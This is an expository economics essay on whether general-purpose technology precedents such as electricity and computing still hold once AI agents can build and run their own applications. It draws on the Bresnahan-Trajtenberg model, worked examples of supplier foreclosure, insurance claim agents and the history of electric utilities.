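# Do general-purpose technology precedents hold when the technology can act as its own application?

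## What is a general-purpose technology, and how could one act as its own application?

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes innovation in those industries more productive. The steam engine, electricity and the semiconductor are the usual examples, and many economists and policy analysts now add artificial intelligence (AI). They use the older cases to predict how AI will spread, who will profit from it and how far it will concentrate power. In the usual account of those cases, people outside the supplying industry had to think up each use of the technology, build it and keep it running. AI systems can now do some of that work, and the companies that supply AI models also sell finished products. Each of these two facts could weaken a different part of the comparison.

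### Three properties

In *General Purpose Technologies*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) attributed three properties to general-purpose technologies. The first is pervasiveness, meaning that the technology performs a generic function that many products and processes need. One of their examples is continuous rotary motion, which the steam engine supplied first and the electric motor later. It came to be used for sewing, polishing and cutting, which did not seem obvious uses for it when people did them by hand.

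The second property is that the technology keeps getting better or cheaper. A kilobit of computer memory (about a thousand binary digits) cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent about twenty years later.

The third property, innovational complementarity, matters most to the argument. It means that better technology raises the return to inventing applications, and better applications in turn raise the return to improving the technology. Steam-powered factories drove their machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand close to the engine, grouped by how much power they drew. Small electric motors let factory owners lay out the floor to suit the work instead, and the gain went well beyond the saving on power.

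Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call an industry of this kind an application sector. It buys the technology as an input and also does its own inventing, which becomes more profitable as the technology improves. Banks are another example, since they themselves wrote most of the early software for processing transactions. Economists call such work co-invention, meaning the new products, software, workplaces and skills that users must develop before they benefit from the technology. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) places co-invention between adoption and innovation, because the firm puts the underlying technology to an unprecedented use without adding to it. It also cites a 1996 finding by Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein that co-invention costs more where the application is complex or specific to one user, which is why the same technology can spread quickly in one setting and slowly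 in another.

When one set of firms supplies the shared technology and others build and run its uses, the economy has an infrastructure/application split.

### What AI companies sell

The AI industry is a stack of layers, each of which depends on the one below. The bottom layer is specialised chips. Cloud companies fill data centres with them and rent out the computing. Model suppliers use that computing to train large general models. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The top layer is applications, the products that people and firms use. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described lively competition among model suppliers but structural risks to competition along the supply chain.

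A model by itself is not a product. GPT-5 is a model from OpenAI that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is the system OpenAI made by joining several models to a chat interface, web access and other software.

In the simplest case, a supplier sells metered access to a model, priced by the token, a short fragment of text. The customer's software sends text through an application programming interface (API), and the supplier's computers run the model and return an answer. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives a price of $25 per million tokens of output for Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model. Open-weight models are one source of pressure on prices. Their makers publish the parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without the maker's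 permission.

An application developer builds a product on a model, usually someone else's, but model suppliers build products too. Narayanan and Kapur report in *Up the Stack* that ChatGPT, not the API, has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, whereas Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from its API in early 2026. They divide the upper part of the stack by what the customer pays for. Products such as ChatGPT sit above raw model output, followed by AI that works inside a company's business software and, at the top, "digital workers", which would do a job as an employee does. Absorption occurs when a model supplier takes over uses that independent application developers served.

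### Inventing, building and running

Digital workers would be agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. To build an agent, a developer adds software to a model that gives it access to things like a web browser, files and a memory. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. The OECD uses a separate term, "agentic AI", for several agents that coordinate over long periods.

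Agents make self-application possible, meaning that the technology itself can do some of the work of inventing, building or running its uses. Inventing a use means seeing that the technology could do a certain job and working out how the job would have to change. Building means making the machine, program or procedure. Running means doing the job day after day, including the awkward cases. A technology may do a great deal of one and nothing of another. Insurance paperwork is a good example because insurers have tried each generation of machinery on it.

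A motor can drive a punched-card machine but can do little else for a claims office. Yates (1993) recounts in *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry* that in 1895 an actuary at the Prudential invented a card sorter that outperformed anything Herman Hollerith could offer, though Hollerith's tabulating system had counted the 1890 US census. A user had seen the need and designed the machine, and employees still had to feed it cards, read the output and settle the claims.

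Computers took over part of the running of an application by carrying out the steps in a program, but people still had to find the use and write the program. The division of labour was much the same for the first computers, which used vacuum tubes, as for later ones, which use chips. In 1948 the Society of Actuaries asked four people from three insurers to find out what the new machines could do for the industry, and they spent four years on it. They rejected mortality studies as too small a job to keep a computer busy. They also rejected calculating and paying death claims, because the volume was too low and the machines could not yet store the necessary tables. They settled on premium billing. "We are not going to build this equipment," their chairman, Malvin Davis of Metropolitan Life, told the society; the insurers' part was to know their own work well enough to describe it to the manufacturers.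 Metropolitan Life received a Univac computer in 1954 and began more cautiously, with company statistics. Insurers wrote the programs themselves, and programming took up much of the machine's time in the first year.

In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz began using AI agents in Australia to process claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when bad weather cuts the power. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security. Others check that the policy covers spoiled food, that a weather event matches the claim, and that there are no signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum, and an audit agent summarizes the other agents' decisions for an employee, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says that claims reach this final review less than five minutes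 after filing, and that claims that used to take several days now take one day or a few hours.

The agents do most of the work of running this system. Allianz staff invented the application by choosing a frequent, cheap and simple kind of claim and limiting the project to it, and they had the system working in under 100 days. Agents can also help build applications. Allianz reported in January 2026 that thousands of its developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

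At least for small, simple claims, Allianz keeps an employee at the end of the chain more because of company policy than because of the technology's limits. A manager at the company says that payout decisions are "never automated", yet Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims in 2025.

### Who directs the agents

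A technology can act as its own application while its supplier continues to sell tokens, because how much work the agents do is separate from who directs them. Allianz runs its Australian system and chooses which claims go through the agents and who makes the final decision. No model supplier has entered the insurance business as a result.

Customers can also use coding agents to build software they would otherwise have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 that drew 1,719 responses. In it, 32 percent of respondents said they had forgone at least one software purchase because their organisation could build the function with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much spending this displaced or how well the home-made tools work. Some of the work also stays with the customer, who must decide what the tool should do, check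 that it does it, maintain it and deal with the consequences when it fails. Checking can require expertise. Malo and colleagues mention a physicist supervising a coding agent who caught an invalid physical calculation that had passed its numerical tests.

Sometimes the customer and the supplier develop an application together. Allianz and Anthropic, for example, are developing custom agents for motor and health insurance claims, with Allianz employees taking over sensitive and very complex claims. The supplier in such an arrangement could learn a lot about the customer's business, or it could just earn a consulting fee for building the customer a better tool.

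### Four claims that rest on the precedents

People who reason from electricity or telecommunications to AI generally have one or more of these claims in mind:

1. Outsiders invent the uses.
2. The technology therefore spreads slowly.
3. Suppliers keep little of the value.
4. Suppliers gain little control over their users' affairs.

Bresnahan argued in 2024 that the bottleneck for AI is co-invention, not the technology, as *From the firm- to the application-level* reports. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) concludes from history that general-purpose technologies transform societies very gradually and in a staggered way. However, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the spread of electric motors in the United States rapid, though it took about 30 years. Motors went from under 5% of installed horsepower around 1900 to over 80% by 1930.

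For the third claim, Narayanan and Kapur examined six capital-intensive industries: railroads, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and commercial aviation. They found that infrastructure firms rarely capture the value they create, with cloud computing and the chipmaker TSMC as partial exceptions. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar interprets the same history differently, arguing that regulation was the main reason railroad, electricity and telecommunications companies could not keep more of the surplus. If he is right, the third claim largely reflects past laws and gives little assurance about an industry without them.

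The fourth is mostly an inference from the other three. A supplier with thin margins and little knowledge of its customers' business is poorly placed to run their affairs. It would be better placed if it could practise foreclosure, which means denying or degrading an input that its downstream rivals need. The risk is concentration of power, a fall in the number of people or organisations whose cooperation is needed to make and carry out important decisions.

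Self-application would weaken some of the four claims more than others, depending on who directs the agents. If customers direct them, outsiders still choose the uses but do less of the inventing and building. That weakens the second claim, because co-invention was the slow part. The third and fourth claims could be unaffected, and competition among similar models might even leave most of the new value with users, as Silicon Continent expects. If suppliers direct the agents and sell the finished work, all four claims are in doubt.

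Narayanan and Kapur accept the third claim for the sale of raw model output and think that this squeeze will push suppliers into selling applications. An agent that works with every team in a company would learn so much of the company's unwritten knowledge that it would be very hard to replace. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds two reasons why firms that deploy agents might grow large. Agents generate training data as they work, which can improve them further, and cheaper coordination could let one firm compete in a vast range of markets. The paper raises both effects as possibilities and does not measure them.

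### Who relies on the analogy, and who doubts it

Several writers compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies but doubt that the analogy is complete. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects AI to follow the pattern of electricity, whose largest benefits appeared across other industries, but also classes AI as "synthetic labor", which electricity never was. Garfinkel says that if AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, the closest parallels are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, object to the framework because innovation economics often treats technology as something that raises productivity and has no place for technology that acts. They concede that their data do not directly measure how much economic action people have handed over to agents.

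In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) compared the general-purpose technology perspective on AI with two others. The superintelligence perspective concerns an AI agent with abilities vastly beyond those of humans, and focuses on the few groups most likely to build one and whether they can make it safe. In the "ecology" perspective, there are many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. The general-purpose technology perspective, which he judged closest to the view of most economists and policy analysts, concerns how even mundane AI could change the economy, war and politics. In this view, existing institutions have a large influence on the outcome. Dafoe did not think anyone had to choose one perspective, because a person who worries mainly about superintelligence still needs to understand the economy and politics in which it would emerge.

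Agents that build and run applications fit awkwardly into this scheme because they do work that people did in the case of electricity, and they can do it without being superintelligent. Dafoe also did not consider the general-purpose technology perspective the reassuring one. The effects he listed under it included a more oligopolistic world market, a smaller share of income for labour, and cheaper surveillance and repression. Someone can therefore believe that AI has all three properties of a general-purpose technology and still reject the third and fourth claims.

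## Why does economic theory separate the technology from its applications?

Economists who study general-purpose technologies usually assume that one party improves the technology while others invent its uses. They base this assumption on history and do not claim that the arrangement is efficient. In the standard model, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out in 1992 (journal version 1995), separation leads both sides to invent too little, and closer cooperation would help. The two sides are separate because users know things about their own work that suppliers do not, a reason that lies outside the model.

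### Two research budgets

In the model, one supplier makes the technology and several application sectors buy it. The supplier chooses the technology's quality, z, and sells it at a price, w. Each application sector chooses its own technological level, T, which can represent the quality of its products or the efficiency of its production. Both sides pay for research, and each further increase in z or T costs more than the last. If the technology is the microprocessor, z includes the number of transistors and the clock speed, and a personal computer maker's T is the effective speed of its machines.

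An application sector picks T to maximise π(w, z, T) − C(T), where π is its gross payoff and C is what it spends on research. Innovational complementarity is a condition on how the payoff responds to z and T together:

∂²π / ∂z∂T > 0

A sector gains more from raising T when z is higher, just as a computer maker gains more from designing faster machines when the chip is fast.

Each sector spends on research until a little more T would cost as much as it brings in. Because of complementarity, that point rises with z. Each sector therefore has a reaction function, T = R(z, w), which gives its best choice of T for any quality and price and slopes upward in z. The supplier also has a reaction function. It earns a margin, the price minus the unit cost of production, on everything the sectors buy, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that sectors with a higher T respond more strongly to better quality.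 The supplier therefore raises z when any sector raises its T. A higher z also brings in new sectors that previously did not find the technology worth buying.

In equilibrium, neither side wants to change its research given what the other is doing. There are usually several such equilibria, and an economy could get stuck in a poor one. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg examine the best one. Even there, z and every T are below the levels that would maximise the total surplus, and some sectors that ought to use the technology may not. The proof also assumes that the supplier's extra profit from better quality is no larger than the gain to all its users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider this plausible but don't claim that it always holds.

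### Why no price solves the problem

One cause of the shortfall is the vertical externality between the supplier and each sector. Each side's research benefits the other, and no single price can reward both in full, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg write that monopoly pricing "is not the villain". If the supplier charges more than its production cost, users buy less of the technology and have less reason to invent applications for it. If it charges exactly that cost, users have the right incentive, but the supplier earns nothing to pay for research. A monopolist that could charge each user the most that user would pay would have every reason to improve the technology, but its customers would have no reason to invent anything.

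There is also a horizontal externality among the application sectors. When one sector invents more, the supplier's next improvement becomes more profitable, and all the other sectors get a better technology. Nobody pays the first sector for that benefit, so it invents too little. A few large and demanding customers can make up for some of this shortfall. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department was willing to pay for electronic components well beyond what anyone could yet make, and it took on part of the risk by promising to buy them. IBM and the Bell telephone companies also contributed directly to fundamental advances in microelectronics. In the nineteenth century, demand from railroads and steamships similarly encouraged improvements in steel.

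Governments that try to help only the supplier can therefore misjudge the effects of their policies. For example, stronger patent protection for chipmakers raises the return to designing chips but also changes the return to designing the products that use them.

In a second version of the model, the two sides take turns, each developing its next generation in response to the other's last one. The better they can forecast each other's plans, the more both invent in the long run. In 1991, makers of personal computers knew that Intel's next processor was due late the following year and should have at least twice the performance of the current one. They could start some of their design work on that basis, but the rest had to wait until they could test the chip. If neither side can foresee anything, the outcome is the same as in the one-period model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that under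 arm's-length trade, in which the parties only buy and sell, both sides innovate "too little, too late".

They also wrote down an equation that could be used to estimate the size of these effects. It relates productivity growth to the supplier's research spending, the users' research spending and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product would measure complementarity, which they expected to be high early in a technology's life and to shrink later. They left the estimation for future work, so the model shows the direction of the error but not its size.

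### Cooperation as a remedy

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg see cooperation between a technology's supplier and the sectors that apply it as a way to increase innovation on both sides. If the supplier and one application sector sign a binding contract that sets the technology's quality (z) and the sector's own technology level (T) to maximise their joint profit, both levels rise. Other sectors also gain, because they get the better technology without having promised anything in return.

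Such contracts are rare partly because of that last benefit, since every sector would prefer that another sector sign. They are also hard to enforce, and their terms are hard to write when nobody can yet forecast the technology. For a long time, IBM in computing and AT&T in telecommunications informally served as partial substitutes for such contracts. Each was dominant enough to set a direction for its own technology and encourage others to develop inventions that complemented it. After competition weakened them, companies turned to alliances, consortia, standards committees and software "missionaries", which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought would probably not capture most of the gains.

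A merger would be a more complete form of cooperation. A simplified example shows what it could achieve and where it could go wrong. Its functions were chosen only to keep the arithmetic short and do not describe an actual market.

Suppose one supplier and one customer together produce a yield of (1 + z)(1 + T). Research costs the supplier z² and the customer T², and each gets half the yield. The supplier maximises ½(1 + z)(1 + T) − z², so its best choice is z = (1 + T)/4. Likewise, the customer chooses T = (1 + z)/4. Both conditions hold only when z and T are 1/3. The yield is then 1.78 and research costs 0.22 in all, which leaves a surplus of 1.56, or 0.78 each.

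A single firm that owned both businesses would count the whole yield when it decided how much research to do. It would choose z = T = 1, for a yield of 4, research costs of 2 and a net surplus of 2. Two separate firms could agree by contract to do the same and take 1 each, but each would gain by doing less research than agreed. Once the supplier had paid for z = 1, the customer would do best to stop at T = 1/2, which would give the customer 1.25 and the supplier 0.5.

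The horizontal externality appears when a second, identical customer buys the same technology. The supplier then raises z to 5/7, and the first customer's surplus rises from 0.78 to 1.04, even though the two customers have never dealt with each other.

With these numbers, a supplier and its customer should always merge, but this assumes that the merged firm would be as good at inventing applications as the customer was.

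### What users know

In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied a case in which a new technology was available but users were slow to benefit. In the late 1980s, client/server systems began to offer an alternative to mainframes, the big central computers that ran large organisations' accounts and reservations. In the new systems, employees' personal computers shared the work with smaller central machines. Technologists forecast a fairly quick change. Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 large American computing sites, close to 60 percent of the country's total, from 1989 to 1994. In their data, only 1,857 sites gave up their last mainframe during that time.

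Organisations with complicated systems were the last to move off their mainframes, even though they had the most cause to be unhappy with them and, Bresnahan and Greenstein thought, the most to gain in the long run. Benefits therefore did not determine who moved first. Sites that used computers mainly for scientific calculation, which has little to do with how an office runs, switched soonest, while those that had written much of their own software around complex, shared databases were the slowest to start. Engineering businesses led, and banks, insurers and state and local governments trailed.

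Bresnahan and Greenstein also asked whether IBM and the other manufacturers had locked their customers in, but they rejected lock-in as the main explanation and preferred co-invention costs. Customers with close ties to a manufacturer did start later, but there was only very weak evidence that they finished later. The evidence for co-invention costs is indirect, because the surveys recorded machines and programs but not spending on redesigning jobs.

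Co-invention in an office changes who does which job, who reports to whom and who gets what information. Hardware and software engineers can draw on a large body of general, cumulative science, and a company can sell a successful design millions of times. People reorganising an insurer's back office have much less science to rely on, and much of what they work out will suit only that insurer. In the client/server case, even the reusable lessons spread poorly because the organisations with the most valuable applications were not the first to try the technology.

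Timing creates a further obstacle. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, uses "entrepreneurial knowledge" to mean what a firm knows about other firms and industries, such as how they would use a product and what it would be worth to them. In his model, an inventor expects to earn the invention's standalone value, minus the research cost, plus a share of the extra value from combining it with someone else's invention. The inventor must discount that share by the chance of finding a suitable partner invention. Before either invention exists, that chance may be very small, and even frank discussions can fail because the combination is too hypothetical. Once one is on sale, people who might develop the other can examine it and experiment. Bresnahan argues that in office automation, suppliers seldom knew enough to plan a technology around its future applications.

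*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reviews later evidence for co-invention costs. One study found that hospitals that adopted electronic medical records without a large local pool of health-technology workers had substantially higher costs and little benefit even six years later. But Agrawal and colleagues think economists have paid too little attention to benefits. Among 86,879 American business establishments in 2000, those in large cities were more likely to adopt advanced internet applications, which required expertise. Those in smaller places were somewhat more likely to adopt e-mail and web browsing, which required little expertise and were especially useful to people far from their customers and suppliers. When a technology needs little adaptation, the people with the most to gain from it can adopt it early.

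### When the supplier is worse at applications

To include the supplier's ignorance in the illustration, suppose that application research costing the customer T² would cost the supplier kT². A single firm doing both kinds of research would then choose T = 3/(4k − 1) and z = (2k + 1)/(4k − 1), for a net surplus of (5k + 1)/(4k − 1). This surplus is 2 when k is 1 and falls as k grows. Once k exceeds about 2.1, it is below the 1.56 that two separate firms produce, even though each of them invents too little.

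A supplier that had to buy the customer out would stay within that limit. The customer would not sell for less than the 0.78 it could earn independently, so the purchase would be profitable only if it raised the total. A supplier that can exclude the customer and keep the whole surplus does not face this constraint. Even if it cannot invent any applications and sells its technology to final users as it is, it makes 1.25 by choosing z = 1/2, compared with 0.78 from selling to the specialist. Absorption is therefore profitable for it at any k, including values at which absorption reduces total value.

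This result depends heavily on the power to exclude. If another supplier offered a technology of similar quality, the customer would switch to that supplier and the first would lose its share of the specialist's work. A supplier may also have subtler methods than refusing to sell. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a supplier that competes with its own customers and disadvantages them by means other than price.

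### When application research gets cheaper

Some technologies make research more efficient. Economists call these inventions of a method of invention, and the compound microscope is a standard example. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* argues that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the characteristics of both an invention of this kind and a general-purpose technology. In the model's terms, AI that helps invent applications both raises z and lowers the cost of T.

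Suppose the cost of application research halves, to ½T². Separate firms now choose z = 3/7 and T = 5/7, and the total surplus rises from 1.56 to about 2.01. The supplier gets 1.04 of this and the customer 0.97, so the supplier gains slightly more, although it was the customer's research that became cheaper. A single firm facing the same costs would choose z = 2 and T = 3, for a surplus of 3.5. The loss from keeping the two businesses apart therefore grows from 0.44 to 1.49, because cheaper research makes each side's improvements more valuable to the other, and separate firms still ignore that value.

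The outcome is different if only customers can use the new tools well, perhaps because the tools mainly help people who already know the business. If application research becomes five times cheaper for the customer but no cheaper for the supplier, the supplier earns 2.31 by selling to the customer and 2 by excluding it. The customer keeps 1.94, more than twice what it had at the start.

| Who does the application research, and at what cost | z | T | Supplier's surplus | Customer's surplus | Total |
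|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, T² | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Supplier, T² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Supplier, 3T² | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Customer, ½T² | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| Supplier, ½T² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Customer, ⅕T² | 0.82 | 2.27 | 2.31 | 1.94 | 4.25 |

*Simplified illustration. Wherever the customer's surplus is zero, the supplier has excluded it and keeps the whole surplus.*

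Autonomy in the technology can thus spread the gains or concentrate them, depending on who can use it to invent. An agent that any insurer can direct lowers the insurer's cost of T. If the agent instead lets a model supplier learn insurance, it lowers k, which weakens the main economic reason for leaving insurance applications to insurers. The same agent might do both, and then the power to exclude would matter more than the saving on research. Whether the owner would sell such an agent at all is a separate choice, and these examples assume the answer.

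How far the cost of application research falls is an empirical question, and the client/server episode gives some reason for caution. Technologists at the time expected the new systems to make co-invention easier. They thought business people, who already programmed their own spreadsheets, might write applications too, or programmers might guess what users wanted and revise quickly. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that, over the period, organisations took less time to retire mainframe capacity after adding new machines. But co-invention costs still determined who switched early and who late.

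Coding agents reduce the programming part of those costs. The rest comes from learning how an organisation works and changing it. If a supplier's agents could learn part of this on the job, and the supplier could reuse what they learned across many customers, co-invention would gain the economies of scale that Bresnahan and Greenstein found it lacked.

### When an AI developer and an application developer merge

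A merged firm can do harm by giving up the freedom to change models, even if it is good at applications. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model supplier and an application developer over two periods. The developer chooses how much effort to spend adapting the supplier's model and pays a fee per unit of use. In the second period, a rival supplier appears with its own model.

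The cost of adaptation depends partly on how open the first supplier is with documentation, tools and model weights. Openness makes its own model easier to adapt, but some of what it publishes also helps anyone who later adapts the rival's model. Experience also lowers the cost, because an application developer that has used a model for one period knows its strengths and failures and can adapt it more cheaply in the next. In the main version of the economic model, none of that experience carries over to the rival's AI model.

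A merger between the supplier and the application developer removes the fee between them. If users bring in revenue of θ per unit and the fee is w, the independent developer keeps θ − w and the merged firm keeps θ. The most profitable level of effort rises in proportion because, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued, any price above cost acts as a tax on the user's inventiveness. The merged firm also chooses full openness because it no longer risks losing its application developer to the rival.

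However, Xu and colleagues assume that the merged firm uses only its own model, and the resulting loss can be large. With the values they use to chart the effects of a merger, and with no learning from experience, the merger raises adaptation effort from 3.1 to 6.25 in the first period but lowers it from 14.1 to 6.25 in the second. By then, an independent developer would have switched to the rival's model, which the first supplier's own disclosures had made easy to adapt.

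A merger raises the two firms' joint profit, consumers' surplus and total welfare if learning from experience is strong enough, but can lower all three if it is weak. Its effect therefore depends largely on how far an application developer's expertise is tied to one model. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a merger is easier to defend for a code assistant whose tests and connections to other software are closely tailored to one family of models than for a standardised process that works with any model.

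Xu and colleagues hold the underlying quality of both suppliers' models fixed. This assumption leaves out research on z, which is half of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's problem. It therefore excludes the possibility that a merged firm would build a better model because it could see how people used the last one, and the risk that a rival cut off from customers would invest less in its own model.

In an extension, the merged firm is allowed to use the rival's model for some of its operations. It does so wherever that is more profitable, and welfare is then higher than under a complete tie. If learning is strong enough, however, the firm may switch entirely to its own model, and welfare can fall because the firm ignores the losses to consumers and the rival. Xu and colleagues therefore advise anyone judging such an arrangement to check both whether the merged firm has access to rival models and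 whether it uses them.

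## Who built the uses of electricity, and who profited?

The usual account is that power companies sold current and their customers worked out how to use it. That mostly fits American factories, but for at least the first several decades it does not fit lighting, household appliances or streetcars.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), all the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

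Manufacturers probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the old shafts and belts, through which one motor could drive more than a thousand looms in a textile mill. During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A department could then run while the rest of the plant was idle, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large energy saving did little to lower the cost of the product.

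The bigger gains came with unit drive, which put a motor on each machine. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. In return, the owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could use the space that shafts and belts had filled, the rooms became cleaner and brighter, and operators could change a machine's speed without shifting a belt. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers had chosen to describe their experience to engineers, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

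Customers discovered much of this for themselves. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that the company won orders by promising lower coal bills, and that buyers then found other savings nobody had promised.

### Why it took four decades

By Devine's count, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Productivity growth picked up later. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. The rate rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a shared cause.

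In 1990, when many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity, the economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his observation that 1900 was as long after Edison's first lamps and power stations as 1990 was after the first memory chips and microprocessors. David attributed the delay largely to the slow electrification of factories, since it did not pay to replace plants that still worked. A mill owner with a sound steam engine and a building full of shafting could add a few motors, but getting the full benefit required a new layout and often a new, single-storey building.

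Electricity rates and machine design also had to change. The rates charged by state-regulated utilities did not fall substantially in real terms until about 1914 to 1917. In 1901, toolmakers still built most of their machines to be driven by belts, and a 1928 textbook described building motors into tools as only a "trend". David and Wright also reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to reorganise work, and good investment conditions helped them build the plants where they could do so.

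Engineers had described most of the advantages of unit drive by 1901, some twenty years before it became the usual method. Much of the delay therefore came after people knew what to do, and better inventors would not have shortened that part of the delay. Similarly, AI agents could speed up the design of new uses without speeding up the replacement of old equipment. Many uses of AI need no new building, but old software can slow a firm in much the same way, as it did for organisations that were slow to leave their mainframes in the early 1990s.

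### Power companies that built uses

The first suppliers of electric power also developed its first applications. Thomas Edison first developed a practical lamp, then in 1882 began selling the current to light it. The Western Edison Light Company, which the Encyclopedia of Chicago dates to the same year, also sold self-contained plants to customers who wanted their own supply (Platt, *The Electric City*, 1991).

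Demand for lighting left power companies' generators idle for much of the day. Scarminach (2017), in *Hartford Electric Light Company and the Marketing of Electric Appliances*, writes that company president A. C. Dunham saw water wheels turning in daylight as wasted energy. According to Toppila, in *Trends in Promotion and Advertising Techniques of Household Electrical Appliances*, the industry's trade association reported in 1902 that power companies were selling only 10 to 30 percent of the current they could generate. Daytime customers cost little extra to serve, so suppliers had a strong reason to create daytime uses.

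Suppliers helped develop the uses of electricity in factories mostly by giving advice. In 1893, S. B. Paine, a salesman for the equipment maker General Electric, proposed equipping a South Carolina textile mill with seventeen motors that would hang from the ceiling to save floor space and would not throw sparks into the lint-filled air. The mill's owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation free of charge. Devine explains that the gains from unit drive did not come automatically, so the company's sales department used engineers to sell a complete system. Both suppliers took part in co-invention, but neither began spinning cotton or making machine parts itself.

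Power companies went further in the home, where they sold appliances and promoted uses for electricity as well as supplying current to people who already knew what they wanted it for. According to Toppila, they made about 42.5 percent of US sales of household electrical appliances in 1925. In Chicago, the power company run by Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, ran its own Electric Shops, one with a phonograph department, and sent salespeople door to door. Foord (2024), in *Leisure Jobs*, finds that Canadian utilities first marketed electricity as a way to save household labour and later as a way to enrich family and social life.

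Independent shopkeepers complained that the utilities sold appliances at or below cost. Kansas and Oklahoma banned the practice, and other states considered doing so. The utilities' share of appliance sales fell to about 35 percent in 1931 and 15 percent in 1937. They held on to some products much longer than others. In a 1934 survey of 75 large utilities, they accounted for 84 percent of water-heater sales and 74 percent of electric-range sales, but only 20 percent of refrigerator sales and 14 percent of washing-machine sales. Water heaters and ranges use a lot of current, which suggests that the utilities cared more about selling electricity than about profiting from the appliances.

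A court case over the Kansas ban, *Capital Gas & Electric Co. v. Boynton* (1933), shows how a supplier could finance such sales. The companies that challenged the ban had the same parent company, and the evidence concerned gas appliances, though the law also covered electricity. According to the trial judge's summary of the facts, on which the Supreme Court of Kansas relied, the companies sold 80 to 90 percent of the gas appliances in the towns they served, and customers could pay in small instalments alongside the gas bill. The sales departments lost money, and the companies counted the loss as an operating expense, which was used to calculate gas rates. A household that bought no stove could therefore help pay for the sale of other people's stoves. But the trial judge also thought that independent merchants "could not and would never have brought about the increase" in gas use. The supplier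 had more reason than a shopkeeper to invest in spreading the appliance, because it earned money whenever a stove was used, while the shopkeeper earned money only from the sale.

Transport was an even larger load for power companies. The Encyclopedia of Chicago describes Insull's contracts to supply the city's transit companies as "key", so in Chicago a supplier could profit greatly from streetcars by selling them power. Some power companies elsewhere owned streetcar lines. Streetcars were a fairly natural business for them to enter, since both kinds of company depended on a city franchise and on keeping expensive equipment busy.

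### Insull's empire and the 1935 Act

Insull became powerful mainly by combining suppliers. According to *Commonwealth Edison Company*, promoters set up a firm with a 50-year franchise to supply Chicago, hoping to make him buy it for $1 million. He bought it for $50,000 because he owned the rights to the equipment it would have needed. The Encyclopedia of Chicago says only that Insull incorporated this firm in 1897, so the story may be embellished. If it is accurate, it is an early case of foreclosure, aimed at a rival supplier rather than a customer.

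In 1907 Insull merged the firm with his existing company to form Commonwealth Edison, and he later set up a holding company, which exists to own shares in other companies. By 1929 his holding companies apparently controlled about one-eighth of the electricity in the United States, as Platt told PBS. David and Wright credit holding companies with bringing investment into regional power networks, and add that political changes let utilities largely escape regulation by towns and cities. Insull's empire collapsed in the Great Depression.

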